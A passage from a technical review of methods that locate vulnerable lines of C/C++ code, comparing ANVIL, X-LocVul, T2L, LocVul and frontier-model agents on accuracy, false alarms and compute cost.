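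Detectors that rely on such features should do badly on code collected in another way. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) built a test set from complete snapshots of ten BigVul projects, with 1,110 vulnerable functions among more than 900,000 others. The F1 scores of four detectors, including LineVul and IVDetect, fell by up to 91 percentage points. The researchers read the false alarms and found that the models often reacted to specific tokens.

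The rarity of vulnerable functions explains part of that fall. In Al Debeyan and colleagues' replication, LineVul wrongly flagged 38 of 17,809 safe functions, or 0.2%. At the same rate, 913,249 safe functions would produce about 1,950 false alarms and about 980 correct ones, and F1 would drop from 0.92 to about 0.48 with no change in the model. Something else must explain the rest of the 91-point fall.

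BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reports that the predictions of detectors based on large language models correlate closely with simple code metrics, and that some of the models base their decisions partly on the same patterns. Code length seems the most likely of these metrics to influence the predictions.

Listing all of BigVul's spurious features would require knowing which parts of each function make it vulnerable. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) compared four popular datasets and found annotations of those parts only in SARD, which is mostly synthetic, so it catalogued vulnerability features and spurious features in that dataset.

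The same gap affects Pintore and colleagues' plan to add DA to the training loss so that models learn to concentrate on the labelled lines. Models trained this way on BigVul would learn to match its patch-derived labels, including the errors in them.

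## ANVIL, X-LocVul and T2L: finding lines without reading a classifier

If a detector relies on naming habits or formatting, even a perfect attribution will point to the wrong lines. Other systems find lines without reading a detector's internals. ANVIL flags lines that a language model would not have predicted, X-LocVul trains a model to generate the vulnerable line, and T2L uses an agent to search a whole project after a crash. Most of these systems need far more computation per function than attribution does, so a fair comparison has to cover computation as well as accuracy.

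### ANVIL: rebuilding one line at a time

Vulnerable code is rare, so a model trained on billions of lines should give a vulnerable line a lower probability than a normal one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ANVIL*, use this idea to rank lines without training on labelled vulnerabilities:

1. Remove one line from the code.
2. Give a code model the text before and after the gap and let it fill the gap. Models such as CodeLlama practise this task in training.
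3. Score the original line by how far it departs from what the model expected.
4. Repeat for every line and sort the lines by score.

The model sees the largest block in curly braces around the missing line, up to 500 lines, which is often the whole function body. The score has four parts, each of which Wang and colleagues rescale before adding them up:

```
score = loss + mismatch + uncertainty + complexity
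```

The loss is the average cross-entropy of the original line's tokens. The mismatch is −1 if the model rebuilt the line exactly and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty part is −exp(|v − V| / 40), where v is the variance among the model's ten most likely first tokens and V is an average variance. It is highest when v is close to V, where vulnerable lines cluster. Complexity is the number of nodes in the line's syntax tree.

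The mismatch part is needed because the average loss can hide a small but dangerous difference. Suppose the original line is `if (a >= 0)` and the model expects `if (a > 0)`. If the model gives the six original tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.90, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.99, their losses are 0.05, 0.01, 0.11, 1.20, 0.05 and 0.01. The average is only 0.24, although the wrong operator could cause an out-of-bounds access.

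Here is the method applied to the body of `set_name`, with invented values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Original line | Line the model writes | Loss | Mismatch | Uncertainty | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 `char *dst = u->name;` | the same | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 `memcpy(dst, src, len);` | `if (len > sizeof(u->name))` | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 `u->name_len = len;` | the same | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
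| 5 `return 0;` | the same | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The model predicts a length check where the copy is, so line 3 ranks first. ANVIL can therefore locate a missing check, which is hard for attribution methods because they score existing tokens. But plenty of public code copies data without a check nearby, so the model might instead reproduce the `memcpy` call. Line 3 might then score 0.7 and fall behind line 2. The method also responds to unusual code that is harmless, and its complexity part again favours long lines.

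Wang and colleagues tuned a few constants in ANVIL's score on Magma, a benchmark of 138 real vulnerabilities with inputs that trigger them. This was ANVIL's only use of labelled data. A random vulnerable line outscored a random harmless one 66.3% of the time. Model size made little difference. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 61.0% with 0.5 billion parameters and 65.6% with 32 billion.

### ANVIL against LineVul, LineVD and LLMAO

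For the comparison, Wang and colleagues took 273 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, excluding every project that appears in BigVul or Devign. They ran LineVul and LineVD as trained on BigVul, and retrained LLMAO on BigVul because its released version did worse. The last row, which does not come from the study, is an estimate for a random order, based on the average function (127 lines) with three labelled lines.

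| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Mean first rank | AUC on lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANVIL | 11.7% | 31.3% | 41.4% | 25.0 | 61.8% |
| LLMAO | 9.2% | 17.3% | 26.2% | 49.3 | 51.8% |
| LineVD | 9.2% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 38.0 | 49.6% |
| LineVul | 4.0% | 17.0% | 30.0% | 17.6 | 49.6% |
| Random, 3 of 127 lines | 2% | 7% | 11% | 32 | 50% |

ANVIL's Top-3 accuracy is 1.8 to 2 times that of the other three, but for more than half of the functions, its top five lines include no labelled line.

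LineVul is the only one of the four that ranks lines by reading a function-level detector. Because of the 512-token limit, it ranked an average of 25 lines per function, which explains its low mean first rank. Ranking 25 lines at random would give a Top-5 accuracy of 20% with one labelled line and 37% with two. LineVul's 30% is between these, so its attention ranking may be no better than chance on projects it had not seen.

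The test disadvantages LineVul in two ways. It includes every vulnerable function, whereas Fu and Tantithamthavorn counted only those the detector had flagged. The AUC also pools lines from all functions, apparently ranking them by attention score alone. That would leave out the detector's function-level prediction, which accounts for much of LineVul's saving on BigVul.

ANVIL could have an unfair advantage if CodeLlama's training data contained the fixed versions of these functions. To test this, Wang and colleagues collected 100 vulnerabilities published after the model's training cutoff. Top-3 accuracy was 33.6% and the AUC was 68.6%, slightly better than on PrimeVul, although the functions were shorter. Memorised fixes are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

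False alarms are the larger problem. At the threshold with the best F1, ANVIL's precision is 0.62% and its recall 15.6%, so about one in 160 flagged lines is labelled vulnerable. The test must have included harmless functions as well as vulnerable ones, about 360,000 lines in total. Wang and colleagues report these figures as covering only the lines of vulnerable functions, but flagging all of those would give a precision of 2.7%. They accept that the false alarms may make ANVIL impractical as a stand-alone tool.

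### Using the scores to steer a fuzzer

A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and records the crashes. It starts from example inputs called seeds, many of which never reach vulnerable code. Wang and colleagues kept only the seeds that execute at least one of the 10% most anomalous lines. This removed 34% of Magma's 19,748 seeds.

Wang and colleagues then ran three fuzzers for 24 hours, five times each, with the full and the reduced seed sets. The fuzzers triggered an average of 39.6 bugs with the reduced set and 36.2 with the full set, a 9.4% gain, and all three improved. However, they report no run with a random third of the seeds removed, so some of the gain could come from having fewer seeds. They also used Magma to set the score's constants.

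The method also led to the discovery of two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the multimedia library SFML, a use-after-free and a buffer overflow. ANVIL ranked the lines responsible for both in the top 10%. The static analyser CodeQL reported 48 possible problems in the same code but missed both vulnerabilities. A fuzzer suits ANVIL because it tests each suspicion automatically, so a false alarm uses machine time rather than a reviewer's attention.

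### X-LocVul: errors in a chain of three models

LocVul trains a second model, CodeT5, to write out the vulnerable lines instead of reading them from the detector. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) uses a similar chain of models and studies how errors pass from one model to the next. Its UniXcoder detector flags a function and predicts the vulnerability type, CodeT5 writes a vulnerable line, and a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, explains the flaw.

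With controls against duplicates and overlap in time, the first-stage detector found only about 5% of the vulnerable functions. In a test on later code it found none, although its probabilities still ranked functions fairly well (AUC 0.78). The threshold chosen on older data was too high for the new code, so the other two stages would have received no vulnerable functions.

The second stage has a different problem. CodeT5 writes text freely, and 90.8% of its lines did not match any line in the function exactly. A line that isn't in the source cannot be a location, so Le and Huynh replaced each generated line with the most similar real one. They measured similarity either by characters or by embedding vectors:

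| How the generated line becomes a location | Top-1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 41.6% | 0.417 |
| Ranking without replacement | 83.1% | 0.832 |
| Most similar line by characters | 83.8% | 0.847 |
| Most similar line by embedding | 82.2% | 0.833 |

Replacement guarantees that the answer is a real line, but it raises accuracy by only 0.7 points over the ranking without replacement (95% interval −0.8 to 2.3). The baseline is also unclear, because a system whose lines rarely exist in the source should not score 83%, and the surviving files do not show how Le and Huynh computed that score.

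Kalouptsoglou and colleagues did find a small but reliable gain from the same step in LocVul. Top-10 accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.8% and mean reciprocal rank from 0.769 to 0.794, and the difference held over ten random seeds. This is compatible with Le and Huynh's result, because the gain in reciprocal rank lies inside their interval for that measure. In both systems, most of the accuracy comes from the trained model.

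For the third stage, two raters scored explanations of 50 vulnerable functions on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding the predicted line raised the score for supporting evidence from 2.27 to 3.42, but the score for identifying the root cause barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.34. A wrong or irrelevant line can therefore make an explanation look better grounded without making it more accurate. Adding the predicted vulnerability type brought no measurable benefit.

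Even with the correct line and type, 87% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's explanations contained an unsupported claim. Errors from earlier stages were therefore not the only cause, and a stronger explainer might do much better.

### T2L: starting from a crash

T2L, the system in *From Trace to Line*, starts from a crash. It compiles the project with AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports invalid memory accesses, then reproduces the crash and collects the stack trace. A language model reads this evidence and proposes candidate locations, each a file and line. T2L adds the source code around the candidates to the evidence and queries the model again, repeating until no new candidates appear or the budget of $1 per case runs out. It can also run several chains of reasoning in parallel and merge their candidates.

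For `set_name`, the trace would show the `memcpy` line directly if someone had an input longer than 32 bytes. In other cases the crash happens far from the mistake, for example when a program frees memory in one file and uses it in another.

The test set contains 50 crashes from real C and C++ projects. Detection is the share of cases in which T2L finds the right chunk of code, and localisation is the share of the patch's lines that it finds:

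| Version of T2L | GPT-5: detection | GPT-5: localisation | Qwen3 Next 80B: detection | Qwen3 Next 80B: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44.3% | 41.7% | 37.4% | 5.9% |
| With refinement | 52.4% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 39.5% |
| With parallel reasoning | 58.0% | 52.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% |

The headline figures of 58.0% and 54.8% therefore come from two different models. On the same cases, two existing agent designs that T2L's developers adapted to crash data, AgentFL and AutoFL, found 29.8% and 27.0% of the lines with GPT-5.

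The paper measures localisation by recall and reports no precision. Parallel reasoning produces more candidates, so some of the gain may come from longer lists. More seriously, in the published example the agent compares its candidates with the true patch during the run. If the planner uses the resulting scores to decide whether to continue, the search benefits from the labels.

Without the module that collects crash evidence, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0% on every metric. The pipeline probably had no starting point, since a model reading the code alone should sometimes be right.

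### Frontier models on exploitable statements

Current models can also search for a flaw without a crash. In *SecVulEval* (2025), a benchmark of C and C++ functions with labelled statements, the best of five models reached an F1 of 23.8%. *Seclens* (2026) identifies that model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues report the newest detailed figures in *SBVUL* (November 2026). They gave agents 200 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul and the patched version of each, along with the rest of the project. One agent proposes suspicious statements, then another examines each one and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain.

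Their labels differ from those in the earlier sections. Two researchers checked which statements perform the operation that an attacker exploits, such as the `memcpy` in `set_name`. The patches changed only 37% of these 380 statements, and none of them in 113 of the 200 functions. A method trained to find changed lines would therefore often miss the statements that attackers exploit.

In the table, a hit is a vulnerable function for which the agent named at least one labelled statement. In the second phase, a hit also requires another model to accept the explanation. Precision is calculated over vulnerable and patched functions together, and the time is the total per function for both phases.

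| Model | Hits, phase 1 | Hits, phase 2 | Patched functions still flagged | Precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 56% | 26% | 23% | 0.29 | 294 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 57% | 61% | 0.21 | 311 s |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 69% | 43% | 37% | 0.25 | 36 s |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 77% | 66% | 52% | 0.31 | 53 s |
| Opus 5.5, very high effort in phase 2 | 77% | 73% | 54% | 0.32 | 141 s |

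Opus 5.5 proposed 4.3 candidates per vulnerable function in the first phase. In a function of the median length here, 96 lines, that many random lines would include a labelled one about 10% of the time. The agents are therefore far better than chance at finding the vulnerable line, but much worse at recognising that a patch has made it safe. For `set_name`, an agent might report the `memcpy` line both before and after the fix.

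In ordinary code, most flagged statements would be false alarms. Pinzger and colleagues estimate that if 3% of functions were vulnerable, the statement-level precision of Opus 5.5 would fall to about 2.4%.

The figures for Opus 5.5 may also be somewhat high, because the same model drafted the labels and the two researchers revised them for only six functions. Most of the vulnerabilities date from 2021 and 2022, so they may be in the models' training data. However, the models often flag patched code as vulnerable, which suggests that they don't simply rely on memorized fixes.

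Finding the right function in a whole repository is harder still. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gives agents only a description of the type of weakness, from which they must name the files that the patch changed. This remains difficult for current systems. *VulnGym* (2026) adds line-level labels for where the attacker's input enters, where the unsafe operation happens and the path between them. These labels can show where an agent's search went wrong.

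### Which results can be compared

| Comparison | Test data | Labels | Method that reads a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANVIL, LineVul, LineVD and LLMAO | The same PrimeVul functions, cut short for LineVul | Lines from fixes | LineVul |
| LocVul and attention | The same BigVul functions | Lines from fixes | Attention ranking |
| T2L, AgentFL and AutoFL | The same 50 crashes | Lines from fixes | None |
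| The four models in SBVUL | The same 200 PrimeVul pairs | Exploitable statements | None |

Only the first two comparisons directly test whether reading a detector is still competitive, and the detector's attention lost both. On BigVul, where the detector works well, LocVul's mean reciprocal rank was nearly twice that of attention. But the two methods differ little in total reading effort. A reviewer finds 20% of the labelled lines after reading 0.57% of the test set with LocVul and 0.61% with attention. Both use the same classifier to choose the functions, and that choice saves most of the reading.

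ANVIL's Top-5 accuracy of 41% and Opus 5.5's 77% were both measured on PrimeVul, but the labels differ, and ANVIL sees one block of code while the agent can open any file in the project. Some of the gap is probably real, because the chance of a random hit is about 10% in both tests. Nobody has run an attribution method on the exploitable-statement labels. The two direct comparisons include no detector larger than CodeBERT, so they show only that reading an old, small detector is no longer competitive. A stronger detector might give better lines.

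### Cost, and what an attribution still offers

The last column of this table multiplies each reported time by the size of LineVul's BigVul test set (18,864 functions and 504,886 lines), assuming jobs run one at a time. The hardware differs, and the SBVUL functions are longer than BigVul's, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

| Method | Reported time | BigVul test set |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's forward pass, which also yields the attention weights | 2.65 ms per function (UniXcoder in X-LocVul) | 50 seconds |
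| LocVul | 214 ms per function | 67 minutes |
| GNNExplainer | about 4 s per function | 21 hours |
| ANVIL | about 1 s per line on an H100 graphics card | 6 days |
| SBVUL with Opus 5.5, medium effort | 53 s per function | 12 days |

Attention takes almost no extra compute because the detector already produces it. LocVul is the strongest alternative and takes a moderate amount of compute, but it needs line labels for training. ANVIL and the agents don't need line labels, but they take more than 10,000 times as much compute as attention.

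A fast detector could screen code for a slower locator, but this helps only if it passes on the vulnerable functions. Le and Huynh calculated that screening would cut their average time from 788 to 415 ms on 200 functions, 100 of them vulnerable. They assumed that the detector would pass on all 100, but the same type of detector passed only about 5% of vulnerable functions in their stricter test.

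Attributions also describe the detector itself, which none of these other methods can do. An agent may find the overflow in `set_name` without revealing that a deployed detector had flagged the function for its variable names. Al Debeyan and colleagues used integrated gradients in this way when they noticed positive scores on comments and removed the comments from the training data. This use requires a method that covers the whole network, which takes one backward pass with AttnLRP or up to a few hundred with integrated gradients. LineVul's first-layer attention takes less computation than either, but it leaves out the later layers and the classifier, so it explains little about the detector's verdict.
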